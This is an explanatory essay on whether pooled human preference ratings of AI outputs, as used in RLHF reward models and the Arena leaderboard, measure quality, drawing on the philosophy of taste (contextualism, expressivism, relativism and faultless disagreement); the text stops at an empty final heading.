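# Whether pooled human preference ratings measure the quality of AI outputs

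## How ratings of AI outputs are collected and pooled

A human preference rating is a person's recorded judgment of something an AI system has produced, such as an answer, a summary or an image. It is either a score on a scale or a choice between two outputs. Developers collect thousands or millions of these judgments and combine them into one number or ranking, called the pooled rating. They use it to train language models to produce outputs that people would rate highly, and to rank finished models against each other. They usually treat it as a measure of quality, meaning how good an output is for its purpose. Whether it measures quality depends on how raters make their judgments and how those judgments are combined.

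Developers turned to ratings because nobody can write down in advance what makes an explanation clear or a poem good. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training with human feedback, Nathan Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a leading model of early 2025, and asks which is better. There is no answer key, but readers can still choose between the poems, even if they couldn't write a better one.

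### Scores, choices and instructions

Raters either score a single output, say 4 out of 5, or make a pairwise choice, picking one of two outputs for the same prompt (the text a user typed in). Scores are hard to compare across raters because one person's 4 is another person's 3. In *Chatbot Arena*, the founding paper of the best-known public ranking, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they asked for choices instead because they could not hold a large crowd of users to one grading rubric.

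Comparison removes differences in how generously people mark, but it also loses information. A vote for A over B looks the same whether A was excellent and B passable or both were poor. Some interfaces recover part of this information. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with no midpoint, which forced them to lean one way. Arena, the site that Chiang and colleagues built, has buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 95 papers, found that most comparison set-ups used to collect training data gave raters no way to reject both outputs. Even when finer grades are collected, most are lost before training because, according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the data to pairs of one chosen and one rejected output.

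The question that raters are asked varies between projects. Some ask which output is better, others which one the rater prefers or which is more helpful. Arena mixes several of these. Its *How It Works* page tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", then asks them to choose their "preferred response" under the heading "Vote for the Best". NVIDIA, which runs a similar comparison tool, hides the models' names so that the preference will rest "solely on output quality", as though preference and quality were the same. Paid raters get longer instructions. OpenAI's guidance for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, explained at length how to rank outputs as helpful, truthful and harmless, but companies rarely publish such documents. The research literature is not much more explicit. Kirk and colleagues found many papers that aimed at "high-quality" text with little discussion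 of whether people agree on what that is.

Developers have mostly hired crowdworkers to rate outputs for training data, through firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Upwork. These workers often judge answers to other people's questions. Arena's voters are unpaid and judge answers to their own prompts.

### From choices to strengths

To turn a pile of choices into numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output one number, its strength. If a and b are the strengths of outputs A and B, then

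P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a - b)))

The probability is one half when the strengths are equal, and it approaches 1 as a's strength increases relative to b's. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the strengths, adding 10 to every strength changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no zero point above which an answer counts as good.

Suppose that 100 people compare answers A and B to one prompt, and 62 choose A. Turning the formula round gives the difference in strength as the natural logarithm of the odds:

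a - b = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49

Public rankings usually report such differences on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Arena's notebook code, reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), uses base-10 logarithms and a factor of 400, so A's lead over B is 400 × log10(0.62 / 0.38), or about 85 points. Arena also adds 1,000 to every rating. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call this kind of rescaling purely cosmetic because it doesn't change the predictions.

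With only two answers, the formula just expresses the vote in different units. It becomes useful when there are many outputs and most pairs have never been compared. If A beats B by 62 votes to 38, and B beats a third answer, C, by the same margin, then A's strength is 0.98 higher than C's. The formula predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A over C, even though nobody has compared the two.

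The prediction assumes that each output has a single strength, which is the same for all raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual approach as treating raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. Two different crowds could have produced the 62 votes. In one, every person leans slightly towards A and would pick it 62 times out of 100. In the other, 62 people would always pick A and 38 would always pick B. The formula gives 0.49 for both. But in the second crowd the prediction about C may be far off, because the people who prefer A to B need not be the people who prefer B to C. If each person has a fixed ranking of the three answers, anywhere from 24 to 100 people could prefer A to C.

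### From strengths to a trained model

The main use of these strengths in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out its three stages:

1. Developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on example prompts with suitable responses.
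2. Raters compare outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, its estimate of the response's strength. Training adjusts these numbers until they fit the raters' choices as closely as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. The language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores.

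The reward model is needed because people could not read everything generated in the third stage. It has to generalize from a limited set of human judgments to responses, prompts and users that those judgments did not cover.

The third stage also includes a penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, training maximises the average reward minus 1/β times a measure of how far the model's responses have drifted (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). In the ideal case, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β × reward). The developer sets β, and a high value can turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniform output from the model. Suppose the starting model produced A and B equally often, and raters split 62 to 38 as before. With β at 1, the trained model produces A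 and B in the same proportions as the vote. With β at 5, the ratio is about 92 to 8.

By 2026, human ratings are one of several sources of training signal. Where a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or a program that must pass tests, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. Even pairs of chosen and rejected outputs can now be made without human raters. Developers can label a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected, or use a few lines of code to check whether a response followed an instruction to use only lowercase letters.

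Developers also use AI judges, which are language models that evaluate outputs in place of people. Kirk and colleagues describe an early version from 2022, in which people wrote a set of principles and an AI system applied them during training. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, that draws on behaviour such as file downloads and retries, and in October the site added an AI judge to decide when an agent's command had failed. There is still demand for human votes. Lambert cites an annualised revenue of about $100 million for Arena in 2026, some eight months after it began selling comparison testing to companies. Some AI judges are meant to imitate human ratings, as Chiang and colleagues say of the early use of GPT-4, so the question of what human ratings measure applies to them too.

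### How Arena ranks models

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of university researchers. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking.

Arena estimates a strength for each model rather than for a single answer, as in the example of A and B. An Arena rating therefore averages over both the visitors and everything they chose to ask, so a model could lead the table and still lose most votes on legal questions.

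At first, Arena updated ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after every game. It switched to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023, reasoning that the order of votes should not matter because most language models stay fixed, while chess players improve with time. It counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes for a model before it enters the table. Arena shows some models to visitors more often than others, and reweights the votes to keep this from skewing the ratings.

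On 22 November 2026, Arena's table for text covered 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the next model, and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493. A 7-point gap corresponds to a predicted vote split of about 51 to 49, and the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place corresponds to about 55 to 45. Answer A's 85-point lead is two and a half times that larger gap, although 38 people in 100 still chose B.

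### Reliability and validity

Researchers who study measurement distinguish reliability, the extent to which repeated measurements give the same answer, from validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what people take it to measure. People tend to confuse the two when there are many votes.

More raters improve reliability. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval around 62 per cent runs from about 52 to 71 per cent, which corresponds to an Elo lead of between 15 and 155 points. With 10,000 people and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 61 and 63 per cent. Arena reports this kind of uncertainty by showing the range of ranks that the intervals allow beside each model's rank.

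Ratings can be highly reliable without being valid. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and its staff found that the resulting votes were biased towards the answer on the left. If all 100 people in the example had seen A on the left, and 8 of the 62 who chose it had done so only because of its position, A would have received 54 votes on the text alone. Another 100 people shown the same layout would still give A about 62 votes, and adding more voters would narrow the interval around that figure without removing the bias. Arena corrected its own results by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry calculation that estimates the bias and removes it.

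Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect a subtler fault of the same type. Raters who work for long periods under stress may come to reward different answers. If stress pushes many of them in the same direction, averaging will not remove the effect. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not shown that the effect occurs. Their more general point holds even if the hypothesis is wrong. A preference label records a comparative judgement that someone made in a particular situation, and it does not measure quality directly.

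Correcting for position is uncontroversial because whether an answer appears on the left or the right has no bearing on its quality. It is harder to decide whether to correct for length and layout. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, introduced "style control", a version of the ranking that adjusts for the length of answers and for their headings, bold type and lists. Statisticians can estimate how much length affects votes, but whether to adjust for it depends on what the ranking is supposed to measure. The adjustment removes a distortion if the ranking is supposed to measure the substance of the answers, but it removes part of what the ranking should measure if the aim is to measure what people like and they like long answers with headings.

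We can judge whether the 62 percent figure is valid only once we know what it is meant to measure. It may show that more people liked A (the satisfaction view), that A is better by a standard most of these raters hold, or that A is better regardless of who judges it. We cannot choose between these readings from the calculation, because the difference between the strengths a and b is 0.49 whether they represent amounts of liking, degrees of fit to a standard, or amounts of quality.

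## The view that a rating reports the rater's satisfaction

The simplest reading of the 62 votes for answer A is that 62 people liked it more than answer B. On this reading, called the satisfaction view, a rater who calls A better is describing her own response, much as a diner does when she calls a dessert delicious. Philosophers have developed this view mostly for food, where it is most plausible.

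The view is attractive partly because it requires little of raters, who only have to read two answers and click on the one they like more. Marques and García-Carpintero's *Disagreement about Taste* discusses a rule that the philosopher John MacFarlane proposed for "tasty": someone who knows first-hand how something tastes should call it tasty if and only if its flavour pleases them. Raters could follow the same rule with "better". Arena's instruction to choose the answer that "best fits your needs" comes close to this.

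The view also makes sense of how much people's responses vary. Marques and García-Carpintero adapt an argument from work on colour. One surface can produce different colour experiences in different observers, and there seems to be no good reason to call any one of them correct. So "red" plausibly means something like "looks red to observers of this kind in these conditions", and "tasty" may work the same way. Suppose a chemist and a twelve-year-old read two explanations of why ice floats. The child prefers the one with an analogy, and the chemist the one about hydrogen bonds. On the satisfaction view, neither has misjudged anything, and we need not decide whose response reveals how good the explanations really are.

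### Stating a liking and voicing one

The view has two forms. On the first, contextualism, "A is better" states a different fact depending on who says it, as "I am hungry" does. When a rater, Ana, says it, she claims that A meets her own standard better than B does. Ninan (2024), in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, gives a contextualist version for food, on which "the crème caramel is delicious" is true if the speaker is disposed to like its taste. Ana's claim may be false by her own standard if she was tired and would normally have preferred B.

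Expressivists hold that when Ana says "A is better", she expresses her liking and does not describe it, much as someone in pain might say "ouch" rather than "I am in pain". On the purest version, "A is better" is neither true nor false, because it isn't used to represent how things are. Many expressivists about moral language start from the connection between calling something good and being drawn to it. *Assertion, Expression, Experience* (Willer and Kennedy 2019) quotes Charles Stevenson's 1937 remark that goodness must have a kind of "magnetism", by which anyone who recognises a thing as good must become more inclined to act in its favour.

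Neither contextualism nor pure expressivism is a form of relativism, which holds that Ana's claim can be true by her standard and false by that of another rater, Ben. A contextualist takes the claim to be about Ana's standard, so if it is true, Ben should accept it even if he prefers B. A pure expressivist holds that the claim is neither true nor false, so its truth cannot vary between Ana and Ben.

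### The acquaintance inference

The best linguistic evidence for a link between evaluation and liking is that it sounds wrong to call a food tasty and then admit to never having tried it. In Willer and Kennedy's example, Alex does this when he recommends the sea urchin in a Japanese restaurant. "It's not tasty" would be just as odd from someone who had never tried it. In both cases, listeners assume that the speaker has tasted the food, an assumption linguists call the acquaintance inference. The inference does not arise for "gluten-free", which Alex could say because a waiter told him so. It disappears when the speaker hedges ("it must be tasty") or describes someone else's taste, as cat owners do when they call the cat's food tasty.

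The satisfaction view can explain why calling a dish delicious implies having tasted it. On this view, the speaker is expressing their liking of its taste, and nobody can like a taste they have not had.

Ninan makes this precise with a record of what a person has tried. If you liked the crème caramel, disliked the sponge cake and haven't tried the apple tart, your record has a 1 for the first, a 0 for the second and a blank for the third. Filling every blank with a 1 or a 0 gives a completed record, so a record with n blanks has 2ⁿ possible completions. You may assert a sentence only if you believe it and it is true on every completed record.

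"The apple tart is delicious" fails on the record that gives the tart a 0, and "the apple tart is not delicious" fails on the other record. "Either the tart is delicious or it isn't" passes on both, and it sounds fine from someone who has never tried the tart. The rule also predicts that you can say "exactly two of these desserts are delicious" only if you have tasted all three.

Willer and Kennedy reach a similar result by arguing that an assertion expresses a state of mind when the norms of the language require the speaker to be in that state. Calling food "gluten-free" requires a belief, which can come from any source. Calling it "tasty" normally requires an attitude that only experience can produce: the speaker's experiences must settle whether the food is tasty. A separate norm requires her to believe what she says. Willer and Kennedy allow that someone may know that the liquorice is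 tasty from the fact that it is Finnish, but this person lacks the attitude that a plain "it's tasty" expresses.

An objectivist could answer that tasting is how people find out whether food is delicious. Ninan was sympathetic to such an account in 2014, but he now thinks it has trouble with more complex sentences. For example, it does not explain why "something on the table is delicious" suggests that the speaker has tasted something there. Even if he is right, the evidence does not establish the satisfaction view, because Ninan built his own account to be compatible with contextualism, relativism and pure expressivism. His account concerns when a person may make a claim, not what would make the claim true.

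### Whether "helpful" behaves like "delicious"

Developers more often ask which answer is helpful than which is delicious, and evaluative words differ in how closely they depend on the speaker's experience. Silk, in *Evaluational Adjectives*, asked 45 English speakers how natural various remarks sounded, from 1 (completely unnatural) to 7 (completely natural). The averages were:

| Type of remark | tasty | beautiful | wrong |
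|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker applies the word without first-hand experience | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| The speaker does not share the attitude but allows that the word may apply | 3.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| The speaker supposes that the word applies although everyone's attitude is the opposite | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

Silk did not test "helpful", but it seems closer to "wrong" than to "tasty". It is normal to say "The new tax guide is helpful; I haven't read it, but three of my colleagues filed their returns with it" or "I didn't like that answer, but maybe it was helpful". Silk warns against assuming that such differences between words come from their meanings, since they may reflect what speakers believe about food and morals. Either way, evidence about desserts gives limited support to the satisfaction view of helpfulness. It may give less still if Sundell (2016), in *The tasty, the bold, and the beautiful*,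 is right to doubt that even "tasty" has praise built into its meaning.

A defender of the view can reply that "helpful" always means helpful to someone, and that the tax guide satisfied the colleagues. That is fair, but it raises a problem with hired raters, who often judge answers to other people's questions. Like the cat owner, they are guessing what would satisfy someone else, and they may guess badly. The view fits an Arena visitor much better, since she typed the question herself. It is most convincing for outputs such as the goldfish poems and least convincing when raters are told to judge whether an answer is truthful.

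### The pooled rating as a poll

If each vote reports which answer one person liked better, the pooled rating is a poll. The 62 votes give an estimate of the share of the raters' population that would prefer A to B. A company deciding which of two models to offer to that same population has good reason to want this number. However, Arena's visitors may have different preferences from nurses or schoolchildren. The poll also does not measure how widely people like an answer, because a vote for A does not show how much the voter liked either answer or how strong the preference was.

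Inferring "A is better" from "most people prefer A" requires a further premise. Willer and Kennedy illustrate this with someone who has never tried sea urchin. That person can say that, since everyone else obviously enjoys it, it must be delicious, but "Since everyone else obviously enjoys it, it is delicious" sounds odd. The word "must" marks an inference from other people's enjoyment. Stevenson had made a similar point against Hume, whom he took to define "good" as what the majority approve of. He argued that a person can see that the majority approve of something and not feel drawn to it at all.

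For a contextualist, the missing premise is that your standard resembles the raters' standards. If it does, the poll is evidence that you would prefer A too. The philosopher Karl Schafer holds that human responses are uniform enough for "tasty" to pick out a single property for everyone. Marques and García-Carpintero accept that people may broadly agree about some basic foods but not about raw whale blubber for breakfast, an example they take from MacFarlane. The vote count alone does not show how far people's standards for explanations or code converge, which is an empirical question. The poll would be evidence of correctness given a different premise, that people tend to like answers because they are correct. The satisfaction view includes neither this premise nor the one about similar standards.

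The same holds for a reward model trained on the votes. On this view, its score predicts how people would choose, much as someone who has only watched others eat might say the food "must be delicious."

### Liking now, liking later and being better off

"Satisfaction" can mean several things, and a vote directly records only one of them. Marques and García-Carpintero point out that even minimally reflective speakers distinguish "is tasty" from "feels tasty to me now". Good food can taste of nothing to someone with a cold. Ninan similarly distinguishes having liked something from being disposed to like it.

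Suppose Ana asks for a program to sort her holiday photographs. She prefers answer A, which is short and friendly, and votes for it at once. The next day she finds that the program has deleted forty pictures. She was truly satisfied when she voted, though she is dissatisfied now. A contextualist can say that she misapplied her own standard, because she wanted a program that kept her photographs and A only seemed to provide one. An expressivist can say that she expressed one attitude when she voted and a different one the next day. On either account, a poll taken immediately after reading estimates only her first response. A developer who wants to know about the later one has to ask again or assume that the two usually agree.

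An answer can satisfy a rater without benefiting her. If Ana never opens the folder again, she may stay satisfied with A for years, even though she lost the photographs because of it. Flattery can also please people while harming them. Anyone who defines a good answer as one that leaves the user better off rejects the satisfaction view, because under that definition Ana's satisfaction, early or late, doesn't determine whether the answer was good.

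### Lost disagreement

The main objection to contextualism is that it implies people don't disagree in cases where they seem to. Marques and García-Carpintero imagine two experienced food critics. One says that Noma is a better restaurant than Mugaritz, and the other says that Mugaritz is better, so they seem to contradict each other. On the contextualist account, each critic is saying which restaurant is better by their own standard, and each could accept the other's claim without changing their mind. Likewise, if Ana votes for A and Ben for B, and each speaks only of their own standard, they have not contradicted each other. Relativists base their main argument on such cases, in which two people seem to disagree although neither has made a mistake.

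This is not a problem for the poll reading, because a person who tells a pollster that she prefers tea does not contradict one who prefers coffee. But many developers ask raters which answer is better, and they commonly treat minority votes as random error in measuring a common truth. If contextualism is correct, the 38 votes for B need not be mistaken.

Expressivists can explain disagreement more easily, because they can use Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. R. M. Hare's example of a missionary among cannibals shows the appeal of this distinction. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) recounts the example: both sides use "good" to commend people, but the missionary commends the meek and the cannibals commend those who collect many scalps. Hare concluded that they share a word of praise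 but disagree in what they praise. Expressivists still have to explain why two attitudes conflict, given that one person's liking for tea does not conflict with another's liking for coffee.

The impression of disagreement is stronger in some cases than in others. Marques and García-Carpintero describe experiments by Sarkissian and colleagues (2011), who asked university students in the United States and Singapore how far they agreed that at least one of two people with opposite moral judgments had to be wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 5.5 when both people came from the same Western culture, 4.4 when one belonged to an Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture, and 3.2 when one was an extraterrestrial with an alien psychology. This seems to support contextualism, since the conflict seems to fade once people notice that the standards differ. Marques and García-Carpintero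 are cautious about this result because students who know some physics would hesitate in the same way over whether two events are simultaneous, and that would not show what people ordinarily mean by "simultaneous". They also concede that, in the restaurant case, some sense of disagreement remains even when people fully understand that the standards differ.

### Replies to the objection

Dan López de Sa suggests that people who talk about taste take for granted that they share a standard. If they do, the two critics contradict each other. But listeners can challenge ordinary assumptions of this sort aloud. Someone told that it was John who infected the computer can say, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that someone had infected it." It would be strange to answer praise of Noma with "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that we shared taste standards." Marques and García-Carpintero see a bigger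 problem. When two people discover that they meant different men by "he", their dispute about whether he is Scottish ends, but the critics can discover that their standards differ and still feel that they disagree.

Plunkett and Sundell propose that many such disputes are metalinguistic negotiations, in which people argue, usually without saying so, about how best to use a word. Two people who know a man's exact height can still dispute whether he is "tall" because they disagree about where to draw the line. The missionary and the cannibals might mean different things by "good" and be arguing over what the word should apply to. If so, a contextualist can accept that the disagreement is real while denying that the speakers' statements contradict each other.

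Silk's examples show where this reply runs into difficulty with pairwise ratings. Once everyone knows the heights of Alice and Bert, there is nothing left to negotiate about who is taller. But people who agree on the ingredients of two cakes, and on how each person experiences the taste, can still dispute which cake is tastier. A choice between answers A and B is a comparison, so a dispute about it cannot be over how good an answer must be to count as "good", but it could be over which qualities matter. Bordonaba-Plou (2021), in *Metalinguistic Negotiations and Two Senses of Taste*, attributes many negotiations to the several dimensions that words such as "tasty" and "beautiful" cover at once. Ana and Ben may agree that A is friendlier and B more thorough, but disagree about how much each quality counts.

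Silk would say that such a dispute is about which tastes or values to adopt, and only incidentally about a word. That seems right for ratings, since Ana and Ben would still want different answers from the model if they agreed to drop the word "better". Marques argues more generally in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about value.

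Marques and García-Carpintero therefore look for the conflict in what people want. They borrow a point from David Lewis: two people who both want the last piece of cake have the same desire but are in conflict, because they can't both get it. The critics are in conflict if one wants them both to prefer Noma and the other wants them both to prefer Mugaritz. People may have such desires because shared preferences make it easier to act together, as when critics have to compile one list of the world's best restaurants. Marques and García-Carpintero offer this as a hypothesis and support it with speculative evolutionary psychology.

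Coordination describes the raters' situation better than negotiation does, although raters vote alone and don't visibly do either. Developers usually train one model for many users, so Ana and Ben cannot both have the shared model they want. If the trained model favours answers like A, Ben gets them too, and strong optimisation can make answers like B rare.

This reply preserves the disagreement, but it treats a rating as a vote on what everyone should receive, not as a report of the rater's own satisfaction. Ana might enjoy A's jokes and still want the shared model to answer like B, because some other users will be in distress. The conflict would also end if Ana and Ben each had a personal model that gave the answers they liked. If each still insisted that the other was wrong about which answer is better, the need to agree on a shared model could not explain their disagreement.

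## The relativist view that a verdict is true by one standard and false by another

Ana votes for answer A, Ben votes for answer B, and each thinks the other is wrong about which is better. Relativists about evaluation hold that Ana and Ben contradict each other but that neither has to be mistaken. They treat "A is better" as a single claim that is true by Ana's standard and false by Ben's.

### The argument from faultless disagreement

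In *Faultless disagreement*, the philosopher Max Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He takes most of his examples from taste, where he finds the idea most convincing, but he also lists moral value, probability and the justification of beliefs as candidates. *Alethic pluralism, deflationism and faultless disagreement* (2021) divides the condition about mistakes into two parts. Neither person has formed the judgment badly, as a rater who only skims the answers does, and neither believes anything false.

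Ordinary logic seems to rule out disagreements in which neither person is mistaken. Suppose Ana believes output A is better, Ben believes it is not, and neither has made a mistake. If A is better, Ben's belief is false, which is a mistake. So A must not be better, but then Ana's belief is false. Relativists reply that this proof treats "A is better" as simply true or false, whereas they hold that it is true or false only by a standard. They take "no mistake" to mean that each person's belief is true by that person's own standard.

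Ferrari and Wright (2017), in *Talking with Vultures*, trace the appeal of relativism about taste to three assumptions. Applied to Ana and Ben, they are:

1. "A is better" makes a claim that can be true or false.
2. Ana accepts this claim and Ben rejects the very same claim.
3. Nothing in the world settles which of them is right.

Relativists accept all three of these assumptions, and each rival group rejects one. Early expressivists deny that the sentence makes a true or false claim. Contextualists deny that Ana and Ben are talking about the same claim, which is why critics accuse them of failing to account for the disagreement. Objectivists hold that there is a fact about which answer is better, so either Ana or Ben is wrong.

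Ferrari and Wright think the main reason for the last assumption is philosophical, not politeness. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne imagine a talking vulture that calls rotting flesh fabulous, and they suggest that it would be chauvinistic simply to declare the vulture wrong. For Ferrari and Wright, the greater difficulty is that anyone who calls the vulture wrong has to explain what fact it has missed and how humans detect that fact, which relativists don't have to do.

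Objectivists can accept that a disagreement can be faultless in a weaker sense. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends the view that in some of these cases one person believes something false although both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. According to Davis, in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, Crispin Wright once held a similar view but later abandoned it. Two careful lawyers might differ in this way over which of two summaries of a contract leaves out less. Showing that raters on both sides took care would not support relativism, because careful people can still believe something false.

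The linguist Peter Lasersohn argued for relativism from the way people use words such as "fun" and "tasty". *Context, Content, and Relativism* (Glanzberg, 2007) reports one of Lasersohn's examples, in which Mary and John are on a roller coaster. Mary says, "This is not fun", and John answers, "Oh, yes it is!" If "fun" means fun for everyone in a group that includes them both, John is telling Mary that she is enjoying herself. If it means fun for most of the group, they are arguing about how many people are enjoying the ride. Lasersohn thought that neither reading captures what they mean. He concluded that what the speakers say does not include the person for whom something is fun, and that its truth depends on a judge.

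Unlike Mary and John, raters never argue with each other. This doesn't weaken the argument, because disagreement can be a state as well as an activity. *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement* (Baker 2014) adopts this distinction from Cappelen and Hawthorne. Someone who thinks Mozart is the better composer disagrees with someone who thinks Beethoven is, even if they never meet.

### Truth at a world and a standard

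Philosophers of language often say that a claim is true or false at a possible world, meaning a complete way things could have been. "Grass is green" is true at the actual world and false at a world where grass is blue, although the sentence doesn't mention worlds. In his formal proposal, John MacFarlane treats standards the same way, as Evers explains in *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value*. The claim that apples are delicious doesn't mention a standard of taste, but it can be true by one standard and false by another.

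Suppose a standard consists of two weights, one for friendliness and one for thoroughness. Answer A scores 8 out of 10 for friendliness and 5 for thoroughness, while answer B scores 5 and 8. These scores are facts about the world, and Ana and Ben both accept them.

| | Ana's standard (friendliness 0.7, thoroughness 0.3) | Ben's standard (friendliness 0.3, thoroughness 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7.1 | 5.9 |
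| Answer B | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| "A is better" | true | false |

A verdict's truth also depends on the facts. In a world where A is curt and scores only 5 for friendliness, it gets 5.0 by both standards, and "A is better" is false by both. Real standards need not be weighted sums, but on any relativist view a verdict is true or false only relative to both a world and a standard.

The truth of many claims doesn't depend on the standard. "A is 200 words long" is true by both standards or false by both. The same goes for "A is better by Ana's standard", which is all that Ana's verdict means on the contextualist account.

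Lasersohn's version uses judges in place of standards. The meaning of "the chili is tasty" is the set of world-judge pairs for which the sentence is true. The set for "the chili is not tasty" shares no pair with it, so no judge at any world can truly say both.

### Whose standard counts

A relativist has to say which standard determines whether Ana's verdict was true. It could be Ana's own standard, a view MacFarlane calls nonindexical contextualism. This differs from ordinary contextualism because the standard is not part of what Ana says. MacFarlane himself holds that claims of this sort are assessment-sensitive, which means that their truth depends on the standard of whoever is assessing them.

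The two versions differ over when people should take back what they said. In March, Ana tells Ben that answer A is better than answer B. By October she has lost patience with chatty answers and prefers B. The answers haven't changed, and she read both carefully in March. Ben now asks whether what she said in March was true.

If the speaker's standard counts, Ana should say that her March claim was true, because it was true by the standard she held when she made it. She has nothing to retract, and she ends up saying, "B is better, but what I said in March, that A is better, was true." If the assessor's standard counts, the standard she holds in October applies. Her March claim is false by that standard, so she should retract it, even though she was not careless when she made it.

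The same difference arises between two people. In an example from Evers, John says that Damien Hirst is a great artist, and Sara disagrees. If John's standard decided whether his statement was true, Sara would have to call the statement true while denying that Hirst is a great artist. On MacFarlane's view she can call it false, as people in her position tend to do.

Someone whose taste has changed could say "I used to prefer A", so it is less clear that they must say "I was wrong". According to Wright (2021), in *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value*, MacFarlane uses evidence from retraction mainly for claims about what people know and what might be the case. Someone who says that it might be raining in Leeds, and then learns that Leeds is dry, may well take the remark back. Ferrari and Wright think that relativists about taste are moved instead by the appearance of disagreement.

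The choice between the versions affects whether a developer can still call a stored vote true. If the speaker's standard counts, Ana's vote from March remains true however her taste changes. If the assessor's standard counts, the vote is false as she assesses it in October, and a developer who still trains on it is using a verdict she would now reject.

### Whether context is enough

Glanzberg argues that Lasersohn gave up too early on explaining these disputes by context. He starts from "tall", whose cut-off depends on context. The same person can count as tall in a conversation about jockeys but not in one about basketball players. With "tasty", context must also settle whose experience counts and how to combine those people's experiences into one scale. If context settles all of this the same way for two speakers who give opposite verdicts, they disagree in the ordinary way and one of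 them is wrong. For example, Mary and John may be disagreeing about how much fun a roller coaster is for people who go to carnivals, without meaning all or most of those people.

Glanzberg imagines one exchange in several settings. John says chili is tasty, and Mary says it isn't. In a normal conversation, little changes between the two remarks, so they disagree. In another setting, John speaks after they have tasted modestly good chili, and Mary speaks after they have then tasted the world's best sushi. The cut-off for what counts as tasty has risen between the remarks, so they don't disagree. In a third, they are in separate rooms, thinking about food. They may both have the same group of friends in mind, or each may be thinking only of their own tastes, and we cannot say whether they disagree without more information.

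Raters usually work in separate rooms. If Glanzberg is right, Ana and Ben may click different buttons without disagreeing, depending on what the instructions and the prompt settle. If a company tells raters to judge for a typical user, they have the same group in mind, so when two of them differ, at least one has made a mistake. A shifting cut-off could explain why a rater gives an answer 4 out of 5 in the morning and 3 after a run of excellent answers, but it cannot explain opposite choices between A and B.

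Ferrari and Wright use a test to argue against contextualism about "delicious". If a word depends on context, one person should be able to give opposite answers to the same question when two people ask it in different contexts. A head waiter in a Japanese restaurant can tell a caller that there is an excellent Italian restaurant "just two minutes away", and tell a customer standing beside him that there isn't, because the Italian restaurant is near the caller, who is downtown. But if a newcomer to sushi asks whether the sushi is delicious, the waiter can't as easily do the same. He would have to tell the newcomer that it is not delicious at all, then, when a surprised regular at the same table objects, assure the regular that it is excellent and that he was only answering his inexperienced companion. This would be a very odd way to tell the newcomer that he probably won't like the sushi.

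"Helpful" seems more like "two minutes away". A librarian could tell a twelve-year-old that an explanation of why ice floats is helpful and tell a chemist that the same explanation isn't, without puzzling either of them. If so, the case for relativism is weaker for one of the words developers use most.

Ferrari and Wright add that people call a joke funny because they laughed at it, without deciding which group they are speaking for or checking how others in the group reacted. This is awkward for contextualists who think the remark is about a group. Glanzberg accepts that speakers can be badly wrong about what their own words express.

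Glanzberg also argues that relativism spreads too far. Mark Richard defends relativism about "rich" with a case in which Mary has won a million dollars. Didi calls her rich and Naomi denies it, although both are comparing her with other New Yorkers. Richard thinks that speakers negotiate where the cut-off lies, and that truth must therefore be relative to a person. But speakers also negotiate who is included in "every philosopher" when someone says that every philosopher is smart. By the same reasoning, truth would also have to be relative to a range of people, and then to much else. Glanzberg takes the point from M. J. Cresswell, who noted in 1973 that the list of things truth is relative to would need an entry for previous drinks to handle "Just fetch your Jim another pint". If every sentence depended on a list with no settled end, it would be hard to explain how anyone understands a language.

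This argument works against Richard, who starts from negotiation. But Lasersohn starts from disagreement, as he told Glanzberg, and can limit his relativism to words for which disagreement seems faultless. Glanzberg doesn't claim to have refuted relativism, and he has no general account of how context determines whose experience counts. Still, his argument shows that a relativist needs better evidence than opposite verdicts from two people speaking separately.

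### What would make a relative verdict true

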